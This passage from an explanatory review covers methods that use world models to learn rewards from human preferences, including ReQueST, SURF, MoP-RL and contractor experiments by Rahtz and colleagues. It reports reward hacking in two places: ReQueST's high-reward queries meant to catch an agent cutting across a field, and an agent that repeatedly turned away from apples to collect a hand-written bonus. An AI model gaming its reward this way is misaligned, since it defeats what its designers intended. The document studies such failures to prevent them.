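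The agent's experience also has to be varied. Metcalf and colleagues added REED to a second method, PrefPPO, which is based on the work of Christiano and colleagues, and the gains were generally smaller. On Walker with 200 labels, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.80. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker results to slow learning, which left the network with many near-identical transitions to train on. If they are right, a broad set of recordings collected beforehand might work better, but they didn't test one.

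### Which moment decided the answer?

When a person compares whole clips, their choice doesn't show which moment decided it. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) used a world model to guess which steps mattered. They reasoned that people judging a clip attend to the few moments that best summarise it, and that these moments are also the best ones for predicting what followed.

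Their world model is a transformer, a type of network that predicts the next item in a sequence by giving each earlier item a weight, called attention. They feed it a clip, let it predict the state that comes next and read off how much attention each step received. Averaging over the network's layers gives an importance $\alpha_t$ for each step. They then take the total reward $\hat R$ that the reward model currently predicts for the clip and redistribute it in proportion to importance, so that each step has a target of $\alpha_t \hat R$. The reward model trains on the comparisons and on these targets together:

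$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{comparisons}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat R\right)^2.$$

The earlier driving clip has predicted rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a total of 2.0. If the importances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. The added term lowers the first reward and raises the other two, mostly the second. The targets still add up to 2.0, so the world model affects how the reward is spread over the clip, and the human answer determines whether that total should be high.

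Verma and Metcalf tested this on six Meta-World tasks and three from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs each. They report a success rate of at least 80% on Meta-World with, at best, half the feedback that other methods needed. They also infer savings in labels from how early in training an agent succeeds, since new comparisons arrive every 5,000 steps. In the door-opening task, their agent reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, and the other methods took about 550,000. If comparisons arrive at a steady rate, that is about a third fewer. But their agent also needed less practice, and this kind of learning curve can't separate savings in labels from savings in practice.

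On average, the method recovered 20% more reward than its rivals on Meta-World and 15% more on the Control Suite. These percentages match what you get by comparing it with the average of four rival methods. On the Control Suite, it recovered about 7% more than the best rival, which did better on Walker.

Several ablations help explain where the gains come from. When Verma and Metcalf spread the reward evenly over each clip instead of following the attention, the agent did about as well as with PEBBLE or marginally better, so it matters which steps receive the reward. They also trained the reward model's features to reflect the dynamics without assigning credit to particular steps, using a loss that makes two states' features similar if the states have similar rewards and lead to similar states. This improved only slightly on PEBBLE, which suggests that credit assignment has a benefit that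 better features don't provide. However, this loss differs from REED's, and Verma and Metcalf did not test REED itself.

When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons hardly counted, the agent learned nothing useful, as one would expect if the attention contains no information about what people want. Designers therefore have to choose $\lambda$ with some care. Verma and Metcalf used 1,000 for Meta-World and 5 for the Control Suite.

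In the window-opening task, Verma and Metcalf's agent learned better from labels of which 20% were deliberately wrong than PEBBLE did from perfect ones. But random mistakes are only one way in which people differ from a simulated judge. The method assumes that whatever helps to predict the future also matters to the person judging, and Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may consider different states important. In a video game in which a character leaps towards a rope, the attention sensibly fell on the moment of take-off. But someone might dislike the car crossing a painted line. Crossing it doesn't change where the car goes next, so a world model may give the line little attention, and the method would then assign reward to the wrong steps. Experiments with a simulated judge that only adds up a hand-written reward can't show how often people have preferences like this.

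### Guessing the missing labels

Unlabelled experience can also train the reward model directly if something supplies the missing answers. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model answer its own questions. They take pairs of clips that nobody has compared, compute the probability that a person would prefer each one and treat the likelier answer as if a person had given it. This is called a pseudo-label. To keep out bad guesses, they use only pairs for which the probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

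$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of} \begin{cases} -\log \hat P & \text{if } \hat P > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat P$ is the probability of the likelier answer. They set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the totals of the two clips must then differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9.

A pseudo-label contains no new human judgement. It makes the reward model more certain of what it already predicts, which helps if the prediction is right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. When Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.95, the agent did worse. Each pseudo-label also changes the network very little, because the loss on a pair predicted with 99% confidence is only about 0.01. Park and colleagues get more out of pseudo-labels by cropping the clips. They cut a random shorter stretch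 from each clip in a pair and train the network to give the same answer for the shorter clips, assuming that a person's preference wouldn't change. They crop the labelled clips the same way.

In the window-opening task, Park and colleagues needed 400 labels to match an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500, but that figure comes from the PEBBLE paper, not a side-by-side run. In an ablation on Walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

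Later tests by others were less favourable. Verma and Metcalf used the same task set-up and feedback schedule, and found that SURF and PEBBLE both averaged 0.56 on Meta-World. SURF did slightly better at opening windows and worse at opening doors. Metcalf and colleagues confirmed a clear gain on Walker with 50 labels, from 0.21 to 0.47, but on Cheetah with 500 labels SURF scored 0.56 and plain PEBBLE 0.86. The sixfold saving therefore looks like a good result on one task rather than one to expect in general.

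Combining methods doesn't necessarily multiply their reported savings in labels. Verma and Metcalf combined SURF with their own method and found no real gain over their method alone. Perhaps both methods mostly make up for the same shortage of labels.

A simpler kind of guess works when success is rare. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm from camera images to do tasks such as stacking a banana or putting an object into a box. They worked offline, so the policy learned only from recordings, about 8,000 episodes per task. For each task, between 16 and 47 successful episodes had a label at every step, 1 if the task was solved at that moment and 0 if not. The researchers then labelled every step of all the other episodes 0.

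Most of these zeros are right, because each episode could last up to 400 steps and ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task. Some are wrong, since the unlabelled episodes include successes. When the reward model was trained with these zeros, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Training it on only the labelled episodes usually led to much worse policies, and even eight times as many labelled episodes seldom made up the difference. So the unlabelled recordings saved labels here by providing examples of failure, even though no part of the method predicts what happens next.

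However, this label count leaves out the 59 to 101 episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues labelled to choose between reward models trained with different settings. Including them raises the total for the task of inserting an object from 16 labelled episodes to 117. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, but without it a person would have had to watch all of the episodes.

The training algorithm also mattered. Policies learned well from the imperfect reward when the algorithm stayed close to imitating the recorded actions. D4PG, a different algorithm, reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks with the true reward but failed on all four with the learned one.

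### Savings that need no world model

PEBBLE itself needs fewer labels than earlier methods, and it contains no network that predicts the next state. It saves labels partly by exploring before anyone answers a question. As Park and colleagues summarise it, the policy first trains to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right],$$

which is high when the agent spreads its time over many different states. The first clips the judge sees then show varied behaviour instead of an untrained agent's random twitching, which gives a judge little to prefer.

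PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Every time its reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every transition in memory, and the policy learns from all of them again. This works because transitions stay valid when the reward changes. World models benefit from this too, but they also learn to predict new transitions, while PEBBLE only stores old ones.

If a method that uses a world model needs fewer labels than Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, the savings may therefore come from exploration and reuse of experience rather than from the world model. The experiments with REED and Hindsight PRIOR avoid this problem because all the agents they compare explore and reuse experience in the same way. Experiments on methods that use a world model to choose queries need the same control.

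Few-shot preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2023, pretrains the reward model instead of a world model. The reward model learns from comparisons on other tasks, then adapts to a new task with a few more. The earlier comparisons count as labels too, and they help only if the new task is similar enough to the earlier ones. Recorded transitions, by contrast, can help even with a task for which nobody has expressed a preference.

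A more recent method saves labels by starting from a rough guess at the reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add two terms:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

The prior reward $r^0$ is available before training and stays fixed. It can be a formula from an engineer (such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and the object), code from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The comparisons train only the correction $r'$.

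The standard Meta-World schedule in these tests used 5,000 comparisons. When Cao and colleagues cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 5, reducing the labels to a tenth, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Agents with a hand-written or language-generated prior still succeeded at least 85% of the time. Agents trained on the prior alone, without labels, reached at most 60%. Agents given a prior with its sign reversed also eventually reached 100% success, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn from the comparisons that a low value is good.

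Cao and colleagues leave out PEBBLE's exploration phase because the prior already guides their agent at the start. In another ablation, they set the prior to zero and their agent initially fell behind PEBBLE, which is some evidence that exploring before the first question helps when nothing else guides the agent.

Cao and colleagues also compared their approach with the more obvious one of training a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. In the button-pressing task, the fine-tuned model stalled at 20% success, while using the same reward as a fixed prior led to 100%. They attribute the failure to the abrupt change in training objective. Few-shot preference learning trains on comparisons throughout, so this result isn't direct evidence against it.

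Cao and colleagues also ran a small test in which five volunteers answered 400 queries about the window-opening task. The agent with a prior learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the interface showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the answers weren't entirely independent of the existing reward function. A prior also requires human work that isn't included in the label count. Someone has to write the formula, check the generated code or provide demonstrations (the learned priors used 50 or 100).

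The 2025 results confirm that PEBBLE alone still performs worse when labels are scarce, and show that a prior based on a rough formula for the task can make up for much of the shortage. Cao and colleagues added this prior to PEBBLE, SURF and one other method, but not to REED or Hindsight PRIOR. It is therefore an open question whether learned dynamics would still reduce the number of labels needed when the reward model starts from such a prior.

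## How can a world model choose what to ask people?

In the experiments above, the judge saw only behaviour that had taken place. A car had to drive onto the grass before anyone could label that as a mistake. With a world model, designers can generate clips of events that never happened and ask people about them. They can also search for the clip whose labels would improve the reward model most, rather than choosing from what the agent has done.

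### The ReQueST loop

Reddy and colleagues built their racing-game system around this idea. They called it ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation. It works like this:

1. The designers train a generative model of trajectories on recordings that contain no rewards. One part of it produces plausible starting states, and the dynamics model predicts what follows each action.
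2. An optimiser uses the generative model to compose an imagined trajectory that would be useful to ask about.
3. A person watches the trajectory and labels every transition in it as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The designers retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far and return to step 2.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the designers deploy an agent that plans with model-predictive control.

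The deployed agent acts in the real environment only at step 5. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) presents this as a way to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. The reward learning does avoid visiting them, but step 1 still needs recordings from the real environment. The paper suggests using random behaviour or safe demonstrations by experts. Random driving in the racing game often goes onto the grass. Safe demonstrations avoid this, but then the dynamics model has to predict accidents without having seen any.

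Christiano and colleagues could choose queries only from clips of the agent's own behaviour, so if the agent never went near a cliff, no clip showed one. The optimiser in ReQueST composes a trajectory from scratch and adjusts it by gradient ascent, so it can reach any situation the world model can represent.

### Four reasons to ask

The optimiser searches for useful trajectories with an acquisition function $J(\tau)$, which scores how useful it would be to ask a person about trajectory $\tau$. Ideally, the score would measure how much the person's labels would improve the agent's later behaviour, but that is impractical to calculate. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores and generate queries with each. The examples in the table come from the racing game, with a reward model that had already finished training.

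| What the query maximises | What it is for | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Finding cases that the existing labels leave unclear | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward, $\sum_t \hat R_t$ | Finding behaviour that the reward model overrates | Follows the road and takes a bend |
| Negative predicted reward, $-\sum_t \hat R_t$ | Learning about unsafe states | Leaves the road as quickly as possible |
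| Novelty | Covering states unlike those already labelled | Stands still |

The query with the highest predicted reward shows roughly what the planner would try to do if the designers deployed the agent today. If it shows the car cutting across a field, a person can correct the reward model before a real car does the same. ReQueST is meant to catch reward hacking this way. If the clip shows good driving, its labels change the reward model little, but they give the person a reason to think that training can stop.

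Queries with low predicted reward matter because competent behaviour rarely includes unsafe states. A reward model trained only on good driving has no examples of a car leaving the road. These queries can also reveal when the reward model gives a low score to something harmless, which the agent would then avoid unnecessarily.

Novelty queries are useful where all the networks in the ensemble make the same mistake. A search for disagreement would miss these states, but a search for novelty can still find them because it doesn't use the predicted rewards. However, novelty queries may also use labels on states that don't matter.

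### Realistic or informative?

An optimiser that maximised only $J(\tau)$ could compose nonsense, such as a car that jumps from one side of the map to the other. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for the starting state and one for each transition:

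$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The optimiser can alter the imagined states as well as the actions. The world model penalises implausible transitions in the query but doesn't rule them out, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the optimiser is choosing between two clips, with invented scores. In the first, the car drifts onto the kerb, with $J = 0.6$ and $\log p = -20$. In the second, it drives through empty space beyond the edge of the map, with $J = 0.9$ and $\log p = -80$. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the totals are 0.58 and 0.82, so the person sees the second clip. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the totals are 0.40 and 0.10, so the person sees the first. The clips tie when $\lambda$ is 0.005.

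Something close to this happened in the racing game. On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show queries generated with a setting that favours realism and one that favours information. The novelty query has the car standing still in the first setting and heading for the white void around the map in the second. The other three queries look roughly the same in both settings, though the informative versions are less realistic and optimised more aggressively for their scores.

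The same tension appears when the questions are comparisons. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes an algorithm that picked the two most informative trajectories for a car. Comparing them would have helped show how much the person cared about avoiding collisions and staying in lane, but nobody would drive like either of them. The remedy was to make each trajectory maximise some reward function, so that it at least resembled the behaviour of a driver with a goal. ReQueST instead relies on the world model, which keeps the physics plausible but not necessarily the driver's intentions.

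Labelling an unrealistic clip may still help the reward model place a boundary correctly. But a person has to recognise what is happening in the clip, and a blurred or impossible scene may have no right answer. In these experiments, a computer program supplied the labels and could not be confused in this way, so informative but strange queries probably looked better than they would with people.

### A trap that nobody had visited

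Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task. An agent moves around a square that runs from (0, 0) at the lower left to (1, 1) at the upper right. It must reach a goal region towards the lower left and avoid a trap towards the upper right. During training it starts at (0, 0), but in the test it starts at (1, 1), right beside the trap.

An agent that learns from its own behaviour is unlikely to learn the correct reward function here. It starts near the goal, finds it quickly and then has no reason to go further. All its labelled transitions therefore come from the lower left, where moving up and to the right leads from neutral states to good ones. Many reward functions fit those labels equally well, including one where the good region ends with the goal and one where it continues towards the upper right. At first, the network learns one that extends past the goal.

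In ReQueST, the query with the highest predicted reward exposes this mistake. The optimiser creates a trajectory that passes through the goal and continues beyond it, because the reward model predicts more reward there. The judge labels the transitions past the goal as neutral. After retraining, the predicted reward there falls, and later queries can test for any remaining error. Other queries go in and around the trap, which the judge labels as unsafe. The reward model can then learn the boundaries of the goal and the trap, even though the agent has never left the area around its starting corner.

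In the test, agents trained with ReQueST reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts, judging by Leike and Reddy's published chart. Agents trained by the earlier methods never reached it. The crash rate with ReQueST fell from about 90%, when the reward model had few labels, to nearly zero. With the earlier methods, it stayed between 70 and 90%. Some ReQueST agents neither crashed nor reached the goal, so they had evidently learned where the trap was better than how to get past it.

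However, Reddy and colleagues hard-coded the dynamics of this task, so the program that composed the queries could predict exactly how the agent would move in the upper right corner without recordings from there. This was reasonable for testing whether the queries were well chosen, but it avoided a problem that any real application would have. A world model trained only on the lower left might predict nonsense in the upper right, where the queries have to be set. In this task, a learned model might still have predicted movement correctly, because the rules of movement are the same everywhere in an empty square, but those rules change around a real cliff.

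### Handwritten digits and the racing game

A second experiment required no planning. Reddy and colleagues turned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, into a single-step task in which the agent sees an image and names the digit. The training environment left out some digits that appeared in the test. ReQueST generated its own images and asked for labels on them, and its reward model transferred to the test digits better than reward models trained on images from the training environment.

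ReQueST's advantage came partly from its generative model, which had learned from images of all the digits, including those held out of the training environment. It could therefore generate images of held-out digits for people's feedback, while the rival methods were limited to images they had encountered. Learning from a wide range of unlabelled data is a legitimate advantage of pretraining, and the two-stage pipeline relies on it. But the test doesn't show that ReQueST can generate a kind of object absent from the data its generative model learned from.

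The racing game is the hardest of the three tests, because both the images and their dynamics have to be learned. ReQueST agents reached a total reward of nearly 1,700, while agents trained by the earlier methods stayed under 1,000. Each new patch of road adds 10 to these totals, so they aren't comparable with the 900 that counts as solving the original game. One of the earlier methods collected labels on random trajectories. Another collected them on trajectories from an agent that was maximising its current learned reward, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues did. That agent rarely reaches situations that its reward model already scores low, so it gathers few labels on them.

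Reddy and colleagues also tested the effect of varying $\lambda$ and of leaving out some of the four kinds of query. The best value of $\lambda$ differed between tasks, and the usefulness of each kind of query depended on the task and on how many labels the reward model already had. So there is no single setting that a designer can copy. Trying several settings is easy when a program supplies the labels, but people would have to provide new labels for each trial, and those should count toward the total number of labels used.

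### Where the advantage came from

The agents in these tests started in different states from those used in training. When Reddy and colleagues removed this difference, ReQueST did no better than asking about real trajectories, and in some cases it did worse. If the agent will meet the same situations in use as in training, recordings of its own behaviour already contain them, so labels on imagined trajectories are partly wasted. Composing queries helps mainly when the agent will reach states that its training behaviour would not have reached.

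Even an equal result can be useful where mistakes are dangerous, because collecting real trajectories means making those mistakes. Avoiding this reduces accidents, but it doesn't reduce the amount of human judgement needed.

Later work gives stronger evidence that a world model can save labels. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from a fixed set of recordings and simulates new behaviour in it for people to compare. The paper tests it against OPRL, in which people compare clips from the recordings themselves. Sim-OPRL consistently earned more reward with far fewer comparisons, both on standard tests and in a simulation of patients with sepsis. In medicine, using simulations also means nobody has to give feedback on real patients' records. The simulated behaviour needs to be cautious where the model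 is unreliable, and the paper calls this pessimism crucial. A third method learned a better policy from fewer comparisons because it could keep interacting with the environment and improve its model.

So imagined queries can need fewer labels than recorded ones, at least when the recordings contain little of the behaviour people want. But in the racing game without a shift, the rival methods could collect new trajectories, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

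The lack of human labellers in the ReQueST experiments matters more than usual because the clips are imagined. The racing game's code can check whether a real car is on the grass, but an imagined frame is only a picture and doesn't come with a car position to check. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, argue for this reason that the game's reward function can't replace a person judging imagined clips. They tested ReQueST with real users instead, as Rahtz and colleagues had already done with human contractors.

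### Comparisons from the planner's discarded plans

In ReQueST, people label every transition in a clip, so a clip of 50 states needs 49 labels. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) considered this a heavy burden in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. In their method, model-based preference-based reinforcement learning (MoP-RL), people make one comparison between two whole trajectories instead.

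Composing a query can take a long time, and the person has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) addressed this by composing several comparisons at once, but it then needed more of them. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured more than three minutes of computing for a single 50-step clip with ReQueST. Liu and colleagues avoided a separate search for clips by reusing trajectories that their planner had to simulate anyway.

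The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws many random action sequences from a normal distribution, predicts the outcome of each with the dynamics model, and scores it with the reward model. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, moves and narrows the distribution to fit them, and draws again. After several rounds, the agent executes the first action of the average of the remaining sequences, then plans again. The planner doesn't reuse most of the simulated trajectories.

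MoP-RL saves some of them at one random moment in each episode. The early rounds contain clumsy and varied plans, while the last round contains what the reward model currently considers best. Comparing only plans from the last round would often mean choosing between two nearly identical clips. A mixture gives clearer choices, and it still lets the person correct the reward model when its favourite plan is bad. The method then picks the pairs with the highest expected information gain:

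$$I = H\!\left(\bar P\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\!\left(P_i\right), \qquad H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

$P_i$ is reward model $i$'s predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, and $\bar P$ is the average over all $m$ models. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the answer is. Suppose three models predict 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. If all three models predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess, but the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

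Liu and colleagues tested MoP-RL against PEBBLE, which has no world model. A program that never made mistakes supplied the preference comparisons. It skipped pairs whose true rewards were too close, to imitate people's difficulty with such choices. In the table, "further rollouts" are real episodes run after the initial exploration.

| Task | Comparisons | MoP-RL | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, agent sees its coordinates | 60 | 100% success after 30 further rollouts | 100% after 200 |
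| Maze, agent sees images | 1,000 | 25% success after 800 | 0% after 3,300 |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | 80 | Average reward −26.9 after 8 | −46.1 after 100 |
| Hopping robot doing a backflip | Not reported | One example of a flip | Not tested |

Both methods received the same number of comparisons in each task. The results therefore show that MoP-RL could make better use of those comparisons with less practice, but not how many comparisons PEBBLE would have needed to catch up. The tests were also small. The success rates come from 16 attempts, so 25% means four successes, and the rewards for scratching come from four attempts.

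The mazes, goals and kind of judge were the same, but the agent that saw images still failed three times out of four with nearly 17 times as many comparisons. Either the reward model had trouble locating the agent in the image, or a less accurate dynamics model made planning worse, or both. A figure like 60 comparisons is therefore a poor guide to tasks in which a network must first infer the state of the maze from pixels.

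The table also overstates the practical saving because it omits the experience used to train the dynamics model. In the coordinate maze, that training took 1,000 trajectories, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. Including these trajectories, MoP-RL needed 1,030 episodes to reach 100% success and PEBBLE needed 350. For scratching, the totals were 2,508 for MoP-RL and 250 for PEBBLE. MoP-RL used less experience overall only in the maze with images, where it needed 2,800 episodes and PEBBLE needed at least 5,300.

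Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a dynamics model can take a lot of data, but argue that many users can share it. In the coordinate maze, each additional user would require 30 episodes with MoP-RL and 200 with PEBBLE, if PEBBLE's exploration could also be shared. The two methods would then need the same total number of episodes for five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer for six or more. This comparison is calculated from their results, not tested, and it assumes that episodes are equally long and every user's wishes are about as easy to learn.

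### Starting from a few demonstrations

Liu and colleagues also used the dynamics model to pretrain the reward model. They trained a policy to imitate a few imperfect demonstrations, then ran it inside the dynamics model while replacing some of its actions with random ones. More random actions usually make the behaviour worse, so they could rank the imagined trajectories by the amount of noise, place the demonstrations at the top and train the reward model on the resulting comparisons without asking anyone. The idea comes from D-REX, an earlier method that had to run the noisy policy in the real environment.

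After 18 further rollouts, the agent in the coordinate maze succeeded every time with two demonstrations and never without them. In the maze with images, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25% to 69%. The number of human comparisons stayed the same, so this too is a better result from the same labels, though the demonstrations took additional work. The ranking also depends on the demonstrator being better than random, and it can't capture a preference that the demonstrations don't reflect.

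The backflip is the goal that Christiano and colleagues made famous, but here a program judged the clips using their hand-written backflip reward. Liu and colleagues trained the dynamics model on 5,000 trajectories and published an example of a flip without reporting a success rate. The example suggests that a reward learned from imagined clips can produce a complicated movement, but it doesn't allow a comparison with the original 900 human labels.

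### How MoP-RL differs from ReQueST

Like the queries in MoP-RL, ReQueST's queries for high and low predicted reward depend on the current reward model. The two methods therefore differ less than Liu and colleagues suggest when they say that ReQueST plans with the learned reward only after reward learning is finished, whereas MoP-RL's queries improve along with the reward model. A clearer difference is that MoP-RL acts in the real environment throughout training. People judge only imagined trajectories, but the agent carries out its plans in every episode, with a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen. In three of the four tasks, an agent rewarded only for novelty collected the initial recordings. Exploring like this would be risky on a physical robot near people, and Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks and tests with real users to future work.

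It is also unclear which method takes less human effort. Making one comparison is much less work than giving 49 labels, but it provides at most one bit of information, and Liu and colleagues did not run ReQueST on their tasks. They say their queries require no extra computation, which is right if the planner has to run anyway. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that the planning itself is slow and that the person still has to alternate between answering queries and waiting for retraining. They base this objection on MoP-RL's design and did not time it.

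### Newer ways of choosing a question

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) presents Info-Synth, another way to compose comparisons. It searches a continuous space for the pair of points that maximises the mutual information, the same quantity as the expected information gain in MoP-RL. In one example, the aim is to find a person's favourite shade of blue. When only certain pairs are allowed, as with a fixed collection of text summaries, the method has to approximate the ideal pair with a permitted one. This keeps every question realistic, but it requires an existing collection to choose from, which a car on a new road doesn't have.

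*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule to teach a model-predictive controller what to aim for. It picks a starting state far from those already used and generates two trajectories from there, one with the latest controller and one with a controller drawn at random from a pool. A person says which is better, and the method updates the controller's objective. If learning goes well, people should come to prefer the latest controller almost every time. Their answers then carry less information because they are easier to predict, but a long run of answers favoring the latest controller is evidence that it is doing what people want. An unexpected answer points to a starting state where it isn't.

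## What happened when real people gave the feedback?

Most of the experiments so far used labels from simulated judges, as does most robotics research on human preferences. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes this to cost. Rahtz et al. and Kazantzidis et al. instead ran the whole pipeline with people, from the recordings to the finished agent.

### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

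The agent that Rahtz and colleagues trained sees its arena as a first-person colour image of 96 by 72 pixels. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate, or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds).

In the cliff-edge variant, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. In the dangerous-blocks variant, touching either of two red blocks counted as unsafe. Each variant came in three sizes, and the smaller arenas left less room for error.

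The contractors who made the recordings were instructed to explore, look at everything from many angles, sometimes leave the apples alone, and above all stay away from the edge or the blocks. Other contractors then drew reward sketches on imagined 50-frame clips, in two rounds.

| Data for | Contractors | What they produced | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 20 | 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames | 160 hours |
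| Reward model, round one | 1 | 500 sketches, about 20,000 reward values | 8 hours |
| Reward model, round two | 1 | 200 sketches, about 5,000 reward values | 2 hours |

Rahtz and colleagues also report about 90 seconds per sketch, but at that rate 700 sketches would have taken 17.5 hours. The hours in the table work out to an average of 51 seconds per sketch, and total working time is probably the more reliable measure of the effort involved.

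These figures seem to cover only one version of the arena. The arena had six versions, each with its own dynamics model, and Rahtz and colleagues describe a first round of 500 clips in all of them. If every version took as much work, the experiments needed about 1,020 hours in total. The table also leaves out the researchers' own time. To find bad sketches, they trained a small reward model, looked at the sketches it fitted worst, corrected the errors and repeated this until they found no more.

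In round one, the dynamics model generated clips from random actions. In round two, the researchers used two of ReQueST's acquisition functions to search for the actions with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and made 100 clips of each kind.

The contractors had little freedom in what to reward. As in Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, somebody had already put the goal into words. On a scale from −10 to 10, the contractors had to draw 0 when no apple was in view, raise the curve to 10 as the agent came right up to an apple, and drop it to −10 as soon as the agent got too close to a hazard. They also had to draw 0 if a clip was too blurry to understand, which trained the reward model to treat such scenes as neutral.

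### A hand-written bonus for eating

If an agent is rewarded for being near an apple, its best plan is to walk up to the apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added their own rule, which gave the agent a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. (Training used a scale from −1 to 1.) The predicted reward should fall this way when the agent eats an apple, because the apple suddenly disappears from view.

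But the predicted reward also falls when the agent turns away. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply aside, collected the bonus, looked back and did it again. This reward hacking exploited the bonus rule, which the researchers had written by hand. They needed the rule because their reward model looked at one image at a time, and eating shows up only as a change between images. The bonus also made the agent sensitive to the exact height of the sketches. Contractors found distances hard to judge consistently, especially in blurred clips, and if the predicted reward peaked at 0.65 instead of 0.7, the agent got no bonus for eating.

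### Fewer falls, but also fewer apples

In the cliff-edge arenas, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. Rahtz and colleagues also trained R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent without a world model, on the true reward. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it did.

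Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. All of them were mistakes by the contractors who made the recordings, and Rahtz and colleagues argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. To check that the agent didn't depend on having seen these accidents, they removed every recording that contained one, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe.

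This probably worked because the contractors gave −10 for getting close to the edge as well as for falling, so the planner could avoid the edge without accurately predicting what a fall looks like. Other dangers have no intermediate stage to penalize. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot loses its grip.

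They also repeated the experiment with the original ReQueST's good, unsafe and neutral categories instead of sketches. That agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in round one showed the agent eating, so the reward model had few examples of success. Sketches gave it something to learn from whenever an apple was in view. However, the sketching instructions also told people to reward the agent for getting closer, a useful hint that the categories lacked.

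In the dangerous-blocks arenas, R2D2 mostly pushed the blocks around, because the distance between them determined its reward. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task there.

Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches, which take about three and a half hours to draw at the average pace. It is less clear how much human work the dynamics model needed, although it took 94% of the human time. Its prediction error fell smoothly as the number of recordings grew, but Rahtz and colleagues measured this on up to 100,000 recordings of random actions generated by a program. They didn't test how few human recordings the agent needed.

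The way Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings also weakens the claim of safe training. The reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance, so they chose the settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would be impossible in a real application. Their count of unsafe events during training excludes any falls in these trial runs.

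Planning was also very slow. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines working in parallel. Rahtz and colleagues call the human work extremely monotonous, and in one round of feedback, lag in the interface gave contractors mild motion sickness.

### Driving inside the world model

Rahtz and colleagues checked their models by walking around inside the dynamics model with a keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward. They found this more informative than any of their other checks on the reward model. Kazantzidis and colleagues use the same kind of play to produce the clips that people judge. Their method is DROPJ, short for Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications.

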